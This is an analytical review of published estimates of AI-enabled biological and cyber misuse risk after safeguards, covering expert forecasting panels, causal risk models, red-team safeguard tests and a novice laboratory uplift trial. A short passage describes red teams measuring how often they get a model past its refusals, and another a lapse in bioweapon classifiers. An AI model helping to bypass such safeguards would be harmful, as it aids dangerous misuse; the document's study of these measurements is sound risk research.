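# Published numerical estimates of AI-enabled biological and cyber risk after safeguards

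## What an estimate of remaining misuse risk has to state

AI systems that can explain laboratory methods or find flaws in software help researchers, but they could also help someone start an epidemic or wreck other people's computers. Developers limit this misuse with safeguards. They train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller models that block dangerous questions and answers), check who their customers are, and keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) on their own servers. Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone can then copy and alter the model, and the developer can no longer enforce any safeguards on it.

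Since 2025, a few research groups have estimated the harm that AI-enabled biological and cyber misuse could do, but fewer have estimated how much would remain with safeguards in place. The figures often aren't comparable, even though most are percentages or sums per year. For example, one may include every epidemic that people cause, while another includes only attacks by lone individuals.

### One example, four quantities

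Imagine an attack that kills 10,000 people whenever it works. Every year 100 people try it, and without AI each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of a successful attack in any year is then about 1%. This is the baseline risk, the risk without the AI capability in question.

If a new model without safeguards raises each person's chance of success to 5 in 10,000, the yearly risk rises to about 5%. The increase in a person's chance of success is the uplift, though some writers also use the word for the increase in total harm. The AI-added risk is the risk with the AI capability minus the baseline, which here is 4 percentage points. The developer then adds safeguards, which lower each person's chance to 2 in 10,000 and the yearly risk to 2%. That 2% is the residual risk, meaning all the risk that remains after safeguards, including the baseline. Expected annual harm, which is probability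 times damage, is 100 deaths at baseline, 500 with the unprotected model and 200 with the protected one.

An estimate of the risk after safeguards has to state whether it means the total risk or only the part that AI adds. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given year is 1% without AI, 5% with a model that has no safeguards, and 2% with safeguards in place. "The risk after safeguards" could then mean the 2% total or the 1 percentage point that AI still adds. A health ministry planning for epidemics needs the total, while a company deciding whether to release the model mostly needs the added part. The difference between the two figures grows with the baseline: if 10% of years saw such an attack anyway, a model that added 1 point would bring the total to 11%. Claims about how well safeguards work are ambiguous in the same way. In the first example, safeguards remove 3 of 5 points, which is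 60% of all risk but 75% of the 4 points that AI added.

Published work differs on whether it estimates total risk or only added risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked forecasters for the total chance of an epidemic with safeguards in place. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, subtract the existing level of risk, so their method estimates only the added risk.

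Measures outside the AI industry make the subtraction harder. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders and customers, which hinders attackers whether or not they use AI. If screening halves the baseline in the example from 1% to 0.5%, and the risk with every measure in place is 2%, AI seems to add 1 point when the old baseline is subtracted, but it adds 1.5 points compared with a world that has screening and no AI. Williams and colleagues include mandatory screening in their safeguards condition, so a residual risk near the original baseline would not prove that AI adds almost nothing.

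Sources also use different baselines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) measures cyber risk against attackers who make little or no use of AI. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) assumes no further improvement in AI, so its baseline includes whatever the models of 2025 already contributed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its model with another one, Kimi K3. This comparison can show no added risk even when both models add a great deal of risk to a world that had neither. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes "marginal" risk, which is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from "absolute" risk, which is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and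 practices.

### What a reader needs to know about the number

To use a figure, a reader has to know the harmful event and its size, the actors, the period, the assumed AI capability, the assumed safeguards and whether they work, and the statistic reported.

Events that sound alike can differ tenfold in size. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary memo on the study by Williams and colleagues defines the event as a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sets the threshold at 10,000 deaths within three years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counts more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. Its category combines cyberattacks with weapons of every kind, so a pandemic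 and an expensive hack that kills nobody can both qualify. By contrast, a cyberattack question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects forecasts from a crowd, excludes blocked attempts, attacks on infrastructure outside the G20 countries and most disruptions of under two hours. Such narrow wording makes it possible to settle afterwards whether the event happened, but it leaves out a lot of harm.

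An estimate also has to state which actors it covers and over what period. Righetti covers individuals and groups of up to five who take no direction from a state or terrorist organisation. That excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to build weapons of mass destruction, so Righetti suggests reading the results as a lower bound on biological risk from AI. Halstead and Righetti include everyone from hobbyists to the most capable states. Most of the estimates concern a single year, but Saeri and colleagues asked about the five years to late 2030, and a five-year probability has to be converted before it can be compared with an annual one.

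Nearly all the estimates are conditional forecasts, which give a probability assuming that a stated condition holds. Halstead and Righetti, for instance, ask what follows if AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers build a very powerful kind of exploit within three months. Such a figure does not include the probability of the condition itself. If the model in the invented example had an even chance of arriving, the overall risk without safeguards would be 3%, halfway between 1% and 5%. Forecasters who hear that AI has passed some test may also infer that it has improved in other ways, including at defence, so their answer can reflect more than the one capability in the question.

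An estimate also has to state which safeguards it assumes, because a safeguards condition usually combines several measures. Williams and colleagues combine closed weights, protection against jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) and DNA screening. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a companion page to the study by Saeri and colleagues, defines the study's safeguards scenario only as "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts", so each expert had to decide what those efforts included. The comparison scenario, "business as usual", assumes that existing practices continue, so it includes the safeguards developers already use.

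An estimate also has to state whether it assumes that the safeguards are working. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers against biological weapons had not covered these contractor chats for eleven months. If the safeguards in the invented example, which remove three quarters of the AI-added risk, cover only 90% of use, they remove 2.7 percentage points instead of 3, and the residual risk rises from 2% to 2.3%. This assumes that attackers are spread evenly across all use. The risk is higher if they look for the gap, and lower if only vetted staff can reach it. One company's safeguards also don't apply to another company's models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some developers are about to release similarly capable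 models with open weights and no effective protection against misuse.

Finally, an estimate has to state which statistic it reports. If five forecasters put a risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 20%, the median, or middle answer, is 1%, but the mean is 4.7%, almost entirely because of one forecaster. Williams and colleagues report medians and Saeri and colleagues report means, so part of any gap between them may come from this choice alone. An estimate also has to state what its interval describes. Righetti's 90% intervals are ranges that the estimator thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true risk. Saeri and colleagues' 95% intervals describe the panel's mean, and they shrink as more experts join, however little any of them knows. Anthropic gives verbal ratings such as "very low", which a reader cannot turn into a probability without guessing.

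### Why counting past attacks is not enough

Nobody can estimate the risk of a deliberate epidemic by counting past cases, as insurers do for house fires, because no terrorist has yet caused one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper bound on the risk. But the bound is loose. If the true risk were 1% a year, the chance of fifty years without an event would be about 61%, and if it were 0.1%, about 95%. Fifty years without an event are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the lower figure, which is weak evidence for choosing between two risks that differ by a factor of ten.

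Cybercrime happens daily, and there the shortage lies at the severe end. Halstead and Righetti found two close precedents for the kind of worm they study (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself), WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. Both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group of hackers had leaked that April, so they are hardly two independent observations. For power grids the record is thinner still: a catastrophic attack, by the account on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, would cause ten thousand times more disruption than any grid cyberattack so far. (GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a non-profit research organisation.)

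Most of the record of past attacks predates the capability at issue, so even a perfect count would provide a baseline but little evidence of what a new model adds to it.

### Three ways of producing a number

The most direct way to estimate remaining risk is to ask people. Researchers recruit specialists, and often superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments), and ask them for the probability of an event, then ask again with a capability or a safeguard assumed. In a Delphi study, such as the one by Saeri and colleagues, participants see the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own. People can consider routes to harm that nobody has modelled, but a single overall probability gives a critic little to examine, and panel members may agree only because they share an error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts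 Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a rare partial check, in which forecasters predicted the result of a laboratory trial before seeing it.

Another way is to split the risk into parts, estimate each and multiply. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the calculation for each route to harm as

expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

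The estimate of deaths added by AI is the difference between expected annual deaths with and without AI, summed over all routes. In the invented example, a model without safeguards gives 100 × 0.0005 × 10,000 = 500 expected deaths a year. Subtracting the 100 expected without AI leaves 400 added deaths a year. A further multiplier adjusts for how the developer releases the model.

An attacker has to get through several stages, so the chance of success is often calculated by multiplying the chances of passing each one. With three stages at 10% each, 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Doubling the chance at one stage raises this to 2 in 1,000, while doubling it at all three raises it to 8 in 1,000. A model that helps a little at every stage can therefore matter more than one that helps a lot at a single stage. Errors multiply in the same way, so four inputs that are each double their true value make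 the result sixteen times too high. Modellers account for uncertainty in the inputs with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws their values at random many times and shows the spread of results.

The inputs to an estimate come partly from data but largely from judgement. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites older research in which people judged the parts of a problem better than the whole, and warns that this may not carry over to AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues, in work from the organisation SaferAI, tie their inputs to key risk indicators, which are measurable things such as a model's score on a test of hacking tasks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which should produce a likelihood and an amount of harm.

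The remaining method starts from tests of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues describe a procedure in which a red team (people the developer pays to get past the safeguards) works through a set of forbidden requests. The developer records how many the team gets the model to fulfil per hour of effort, and adds the time a real attacker would lose to account bans. It then combines this time with estimates of how long novices would persist and how their chance of success depends on the time they put in. The result is the risk with safeguards, from which the developer subtracts the existing risk. This ties the estimate to something measurable, and the developer can update it when somebody finds a new jailbreak. The method still relies on experts to estimate how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, and it fails if real attackers are better than the red team. Clymer and colleagues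 apply it to a hypothetical developer.

### The published estimates

Several of the works below combine methods. The table also includes the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey that compares cybercrime losses under slow and rapid AI progress.

| Source | Domain | Method | With-safeguards condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Biology | Asking people | Yes |
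| Forecasting Research Institute, laboratory trial | Biology | Asking people | Conditions are trial results |
| Forecasting Research Institute, major risks | Cyber | Asking people | No |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Cyber | Asking people | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | Both, pooled | Asking people (Delphi) | Yes, loosely defined |
| Righetti | Biology | Causal model, plus survey | Not in the headline figures |
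| Halstead and Righetti | Cyber | Causal model, plus survey | Yes |
| Murray and colleagues, cyber models | Cyber | Causal model, from test scores | No |
| Anterola and colleagues | Cyber; no figure for biology | Causal model, illustrative inputs | Yes, as a release multiplier |
| Clymer and colleagues | Either; hypothetical case | Safeguard tests | Yes |
| Anthropic | Biology, with chemistry | Safeguard tests and judgement | Yes, rated in words |

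## Asking experts for the risk with and without safeguards

In a study published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, Williams and colleagues asked the same group of people about the same event several times, first with no assumptions about AI, then assuming a dangerous AI capability, and then assuming that capability together with a set of safeguards. Subtracting these answers from one another shows how much risk the group thought AI adds and how much of it they thought the safeguards remove, which few other estimates allow. The safeguards appear to remove about nine tenths of the added risk, which is encouraging, but this result is much less certain than the answers used to calculate it.

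### The panel and its questions

The panel had 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the experts' backgrounds. Some were on the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories or belonged to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. Others had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity or worked at think tanks in the field. Of the 46 experts, 78% had a doctorate and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments but may have had no expertise in viruses.

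The published medians pool answers from people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity with answers from professors of molecular biology. The workshop attendees have presumably already decided that the combination of AI and biology is worth worrying about, while the professors may never have given it much thought.

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Respondents first gave the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave it again for each of thirteen scenarios in which large language models had reached some capability. To estimate the effect of safeguards, the researchers told respondents to assume that AI had enabled a certain share of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, then asked how particular measures would change their forecast.

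| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with the safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Such an epidemic would happen about once in 330 years at 0.3% a year, once in 80 years at 1.25%, and once in 250 years at 0.4%.

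In the two middle rows, the median expert gave a lower risk for a model that has enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus than for one that does well on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in virology experiments. This is odd, because actually helping amateurs make a virus looks like much stronger evidence of danger than a test score suggesting that a model might be able to help them. Perhaps the influenza scenario seemed narrower because it concerned a single virus. The gap may also be noise, since in a panel of 46 the median can shift by a quarter of a point when one or two people change their minds. Or the respondents may have paid little attention to the details and read each scenario as saying roughly that AI had become dangerous. Several of the other capabilities raised the median by a similar amount, which fits that reading. If it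 is right, the answers are much better evidence about the risk from capable AI in general than about the risk implied by any particular test score.

Respondents also had to suppose that AI achieved each result in the first quarter of 2026, but most of them didn't expect it to match the virologists until after 2030. Because the question assumed faster progress than they expected, the 1.5% probably reflects some alarm about the pace of AI in general as well as the effect of the one capability. The medians don't show how much.

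OpenAI's o3 model had reached the virologists' level by April 2025, soon after the survey closed. TIME's headline was *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*, which is not quite what the panel had predicted. The headline combines the experts' forecast about a hypothetical with a later finding that the hypothetical had come true. That inference holds only if the real result would have changed the experts' estimates as much as the hypothetical one did. The institute planned to ask them again.

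The superforecasters' results were similar to the experts', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo. This is some reassurance, because research on long-range forecasting, as Saeri and colleagues note, has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The two groups have agreed about biology before, at least on how it ranks among other dangers. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a tournament the institute ran in 2022, reports that both groups thought biology less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons. Still, superforecasters who know little virology have to rely on what virologists and biosecurity specialists have written, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

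The bars on the institute's chart show a 95% confidence interval for each median, not how widely the experts' answers varied. With the usual method, which ranks the answers, the interval for a group of 46 runs from about the 17th lowest answer to the 17th highest. About 70% of the panel would then fall outside the bars, with 16 experts below and 16 above.

### Which safeguards the panel had in mind

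The 0.4% estimate is for a scenario with two kinds of safeguard. Frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, have to be proprietary, with closed weights and protection against jailbreaks. Major economies also require companies that make synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) to screen customers and orders for suspicious requests. The institute's list of key findings mentions the jailbreak protection and the screening but leaves out the closed weights, so people who quote from it will attribute the 0.4% to a weaker set of measures than the panel considered.

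The question asks respondents to assume both that AI has already enabled half of non-experts to make a virus and that safeguards are in place. These assumptions are compatible if the first describes what a model can do for someone with full access to it, as a laboratory trial might measure, and the safeguards limit who gets that access. A respondent who assumed that the capability was already widely available would have expected closed weights to reduce the risk much less, and would have given a higher estimate.

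The researchers also asked about a milder case, in which AI had enabled 10% of non-experts. The two measures together again brought the estimated risk back close to the starting figure.

The institute's summaries report the measures' joint effect, which doesn't show how much each would do alone. Suppose the measures work independently and act only on the risk that AI adds. If each removes 68% of the risk that reaches it, about 10% of the added risk is left. About 10% is also left if one removes 85% and the other 30%. A government choosing between a screening law and rules for AI developers would want to know which case is closer to what the experts believed and, if it is the second, which measure they thought was stronger.

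### Nine tenths of the added risk

The calculation itself takes one line. AI raises the risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, and the safeguards bring it down to 0.4%:

(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) = 0.85 / 0.95 ≈ 89%

So the safeguards remove about 89% of the AI-added risk, leaving 0.1 percentage points. The same drop is 68% of the total risk.

The 0.4% estimate with safeguards should be compared with the 1.25% estimate. The study's abstract, as the Forecasting Research Institute and GovAI published it, omits the 1.25% and gives the 0.4% after the 1.5% for the virology test, so readers can easily compare the wrong pair. Comparing 1.5% with 0.4% would mix two scenarios and give a 92% reduction in the risk that AI adds. TIME writes that the safeguards could bring the risk of an "AI-enabled pandemic" down to 0.4%, but that figure covers every human-caused epidemic of that size, whether or not anyone used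 AI. If the 0.3% baseline is right, AI adds at most a quarter of the 0.4%.

Even with the right numbers, subtracting group medians gives only an approximate answer. The median expert is a different person in each row of the table. Three invented experts show how much this can matter:

| | Without the capability | With it | With it and safeguards | Share of added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
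| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 74% |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 75% |
| Expert C | 1% | 5% | 3% | 50% |
| Median of the column | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 74% |

The medians in the first three columns are exactly those of the real study, so the subtraction again gives 89%, but none of the three experts thinks the safeguards would remove more than 75%. With other invented panels, the subtraction would understate the share removed. The proper method is to calculate each expert's own share first, then take the median of those shares. Using means would make the subtraction exact, but Expert C's estimates would dominate the result. The means are 0.47%, 2.25% and 1.25%, which lowers the share removed to 56%.

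Rounding also matters, because the remaining AI-added risk is a small difference between two small numbers. If the 0.3% and the 0.4% are each rounded to one decimal place, the unrounded medians could be as far apart as 0.25% and 0.45%, or both could be 0.35%. The safeguards could then remove anywhere from 80% to 100% of the AI-added risk.

The institute calls the 0.3% the baseline, and its chart labels it as the unconditional forecast, which means the risk in 2028 given whatever the respondent expects to happen before then. This is not quite the risk without the AI capability, because a respondent may expect some chance that the capability will exist by 2028. If an expert's answers equal the medians and the expert gives the influenza capability a 10% chance of arriving in time, the risk without the capability has to be about 0.19% for the overall risk to be 0.3%. With 0.19% as the starting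 point, AI adds more risk, and more of that added risk remains after the safeguards, which now remove about 80% of it.

The same goes for the 1.25%. As the institute describes it, the question assumes a capability but doesn't rule out safeguards. An expert who thought there was an even chance of the full set being in place anyway would have averaged the risks with and without it, and would have to put the risk without it at 2.1% to arrive at 1.25%. On that reading, the safeguards remove 94%. The two corrections have opposite effects, and we can't tell from the medians which is larger.

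DNA screening also lowers the baseline, which further reduces the share removed. If screening alone would have cut the 0.3% baseline to 0.2%, the share removed drops to 79%.

Under all of these adjustments except the switch to means, the panel still appears to have expected the measures to remove most of the added risk. That is probably as much as anyone should conclude from the finding. The panel had only 46 people, who answered in round numbers, so "about 89%" is too precise.

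A more important reason not to read the 0.4% as a forecast is that the researchers told respondents to assume the measures were in place. Respondents could account for doubts about how well the measures would work, and presumably some did, but not for doubts about whether governments would adopt them. When TIME reported on the study, companies that synthesise nucleic acids had no legal duty to screen what they made, and a single developer could break the other condition for everyone by publishing the weights of a comparable model. If the full set of measures has a 50% chance of adoption, and the risk is 1.25% otherwise, the overall risk given the capability is about 0.8%. With a 20% chance of adoption, it is about 1.1%, not far below the figure that assumes no safeguards.

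### A much higher number from a larger panel

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to estimate risk under two scenarios, and got far higher numbers. Their 272 experts, from 37 countries, judged 24 kinds of AI risk, ranging from discrimination to systems that pursue their own goals. For the category that covers weapons and cyberattacks, their mean estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm by September 2030 was 21.0% under business as usual and 12% with "pragmatic mitigations". Four other risks stayed above 10% after mitigation: AI with dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

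The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and 84 people claimed it for weapons and cyberattacks. For each scenario, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In the later rounds, the survey form was prefilled with their previous figures, which they could keep or revise.

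Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigation scenario short because they worried that anything more specific, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor respondents on a number that even specialists couldn't interpret. They accept that the vagueness adds noise to the comparison. An expert who pictured strict limits on open weights and another who pictured better staff training would both have contributed to the 12%.

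The fall from 21% to 12% is a 43% reduction in the total risk. Unlike the biology panel's result, it can't be converted into a share of the AI-added risk, because the experts never estimated the risk without AI. The category covers harm from "using AI systems" to develop or use weapons. By 2030 most serious attackers will presumably use AI for something, so an attack that would have happened anyway could count in full.

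The fall is also hard to interpret. Expected severity went down for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, even though the risks have little in common. Risks that started higher tended to fall further. Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations: experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or high ratings have more room to drop. The study's design can't distinguish between these. It is also possible that people who have just given a figure for a world without extra effort will give a lower one for a world with it, almost regardless of the subject.

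### How wording, sample and averaging could raise the figure

Many outcomes qualify as catastrophic. The severity scale covers ten areas of harm, and its top level includes a million deaths, power cuts across several countries, and a total surveillance state. The weapons category includes the autonomous weapons of national armies, so a large war could qualify even if no civilian misused a chatbot. Broad categories have produced high estimates before. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years.

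The financial threshold may matter most. After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. But the question covered harm over five years, and the scale's wording doesn't clearly require a single event. An expert who added up ordinary cybercrime in which AI played some part could reach more than $100 billion by 2030 with losses of just over $20 billion a year, without any event that most people would call a catastrophe. The change also left a gap between $10 billion, where "severe" losses stop, and $100 billion. An expert who expected $50 billion had to round down to severe or up to catastrophic.

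The answer format may also have raised the mean for the top box, which was 21 points. Respondents who have little idea how to divide 100 points among five boxes may put about 20 in each. The match could be a coincidence, since the panel as a whole did not spread its points evenly. Its mean severity was 3.49, and an even spread would give 3. Even so, a respondent using this format is unlikely to put a third of a point in one box, whereas the biology panel gave a probability for one event and could easily answer 0.3%.

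The full set of results is another reason to suspect that the format inflated the numbers. Each of the 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe after mitigation, which adds up to at least 1.2 expected catastrophes by 2030. Under business as usual, 18 risks had at least a 10% chance and the other six more than 5%, which adds up to at least 2.1. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that at least one catastrophe is likely, since they did not ask about that and the outcomes are probably correlated. Correlation affects the chance of at least one catastrophe, but not the expected number. Overlap between categories does weaken the argument, because one attack with an AI-designed weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Even so, anyone who finds these totals implausible has reason to doubt the level of the individual figures too.

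The sample probably pushed the answers up as well. The researchers recruited participants by emailing people from a database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, using professional networks, and posting a public sign-up form. Of the 826 people they invited through the first two channels, 163 completed the survey. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They didn't need experience in virology or network defense, so the 84 who rated weapons and cyberattacks were AI risk specialists who considered this their area. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and may worry most about the areas they work in.

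A different survey suggests how much self-selection and wording can change answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard University how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% when Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a very similar question in 2023. The Harvard paper attributes the gap to a self-selected audience, different wording, the use of ranges instead of free numerical answers, and two years of AI progress. It can't separate the effects of these factors, but the Delphi study has features similar to the first three.

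The choice of average also affects the estimate. The median answer among the researchers in 2023 was only 5%, but the headline figure was three times as high because a minority gave very high probabilities.

Something similar probably happened in the Delphi study, judging by the published 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5% around its mean of 21.0%. With 84 respondents, an interval that wide implies that individual answers had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the mean) of about 29 percentage points. There must have been a long tail of high answers, because no one can answer below zero, so answers symmetrical around 21% would all lie between 0% and 42% and have a standard deviation of at most 21 points. For example, an invented panel in which 63 people said 5% and 21 people said 69% would have a median of 5%, but a mean of exactly 21% and nearly the same interval as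 the real panel.

The real median could well be higher than that. Saeri and colleagues have made the data public, so anyone who wants to use the median can look it up first. They report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the mean may reflect a view that hardly any of them hold.

### The case for the method

Saeri and colleagues anticipate much of this. They chose specialists over superforecasters because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack, and they accept that this may make the probabilities less accurate. The choice is sensible for a study meant to rank risks, but less helpful to a reader who wants to know how large a single risk is.

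The researchers also defend the procedure. The experts answered anonymously and read each other's reasons, so they could correct misunderstandings without deferring to the most senior person. Each expert spread points over five levels, which preserved uncertainty that a single best guess would have hidden. Six experts tried out the severity scale while thinking aloud, and the researchers adjusted the thresholds in response. These steps make it more likely that the answers reflect what the panel believed. They don't show that the panel was right, and discussion can do little to correct errors that everyone shares.

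Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, citing a question on the platform Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is a lenient test, because a figure of 21% would pass it against any forecast from about 2% upwards. The Metaculus threshold is also only a thousandth of the one million deaths in their own definition. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to a stricter threshold of 800 million deaths. The definition surely explains some of the difference, but 12% is more than thirty times the top of that range, and no one has asked both groups the same question to see how much of the gap would remain.

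Their best defence is in a footnote, where they write that the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that 10% is only a convenient level for comparing the 24 risks, some of which could cross it with a small change in the scale. As a summary of expert belief, the study is fairly sound. The same people used the same scale for every scenario, so whatever inflated the 21% probably inflated the 12% too. The panel's belief that ordinary efforts would leave a good part of the danger in place doesn't depend on either number being accurate.

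The article concludes that a 10% chance of catastrophe after mitigation is unacceptable under most risk-governance frameworks, and it argues for urgent action on that basis. The frameworks it cites include guidelines for dam safety, a field where engineers can check estimated probabilities against how often real dams have failed. The article applies the same standard to the 12% as if it were the same kind of number, though the footnote says it isn't.

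## Checking the forecasters against measured results

Nobody will be able to usefully score the 2025 panel's main forecast, even after 2028 is over. If no large human-caused epidemic happens that year, a forecaster who said 0.3% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.7%, and one who said 1.5% will have given it 98.5%. Those probabilities differ by only about 1%, even though the second forecaster's estimate of the risk was five times as high. Readers can instead check how the same forecasters, or similar ones, did on questions that researchers have since settled by measurement, about how soon AI would pass a virology test and how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

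### A benchmark passed years early

Most forecasters on the 2025 panel expected AI to match a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

Part of the forecasters' error was about what AI could already do. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, ten months before the survey opened. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than about three quarters of the virologists. Beating a typical individual is easier than beating the best team, and most respondents had probably never seen these scores. Still, people who worked on biosecurity seem to have been many months behind on AI capabilities. In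 2026 SecureBio tested an unreleased OpenAI model that scored higher than every expert who had taken the test.

The panel's mistake about timing matters more for its 0.3% estimate than for its 1.5% estimate. The 1.5% estimate is conditional on AI having matched the virologists, so an error about when that would happen has little direct effect on it. The 0.3% estimate is a forecast for 2028 without that condition, and people who expect a dangerous capability after 2030 will give it little weight in such a forecast. Taken alone, the missed date suggests that 0.3% was too low.

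### What beginners managed in the laboratory

A model that answers a virologist's questions well may still be little help to someone with no laboratory experience. Researchers test this with human uplift studies, which Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define as studies that measure how access to AI affects people's performance, in a randomised trial or something close to one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. The research non-profit Active Site ran it for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. The models ran without safety classifiers,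 so the trial measured how much unprotected AI helps novices and provides no evidence about safeguards.

All participants took short courses in laboratory safety and in using language models. They then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions and had to find out which methods and materials to use. Three core tasks served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

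Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the rates nearly equal, so the result is not evidence that AI hindered people. On individual tasks, the group with AI usually did slightly better. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through a procedure before they failed. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

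Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with language models came to see the models as less helpful, while those without them grew more convinced that the models would have been useful.

The trial was too small given how few participants finished the core tasks. Its designers had assumed that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group would finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its results make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a doubling remains possible.

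### What the forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The ratios in the table come from dividing each group's median forecasts.

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
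| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecast for the AI group was clearly wrong. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 people would have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been around one in a million. The forecast for the internet group fit the result better. With a true rate of 12%, five or fewer successes among 76 people would still happen about 9% of the time.

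It is less certain that the panel overestimated the uplift. Its median forecasts imply that AI would make success a little over twice as likely. That ratio is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. It is also just within the interval from the pooled analysis for the same three tasks, which has an estimate of 1.32 and an upper bound of 2.35. The forecasters clearly expected too many people to succeed with AI. They probably also overestimated how much AI would help, but a larger trial would have to confirm that.

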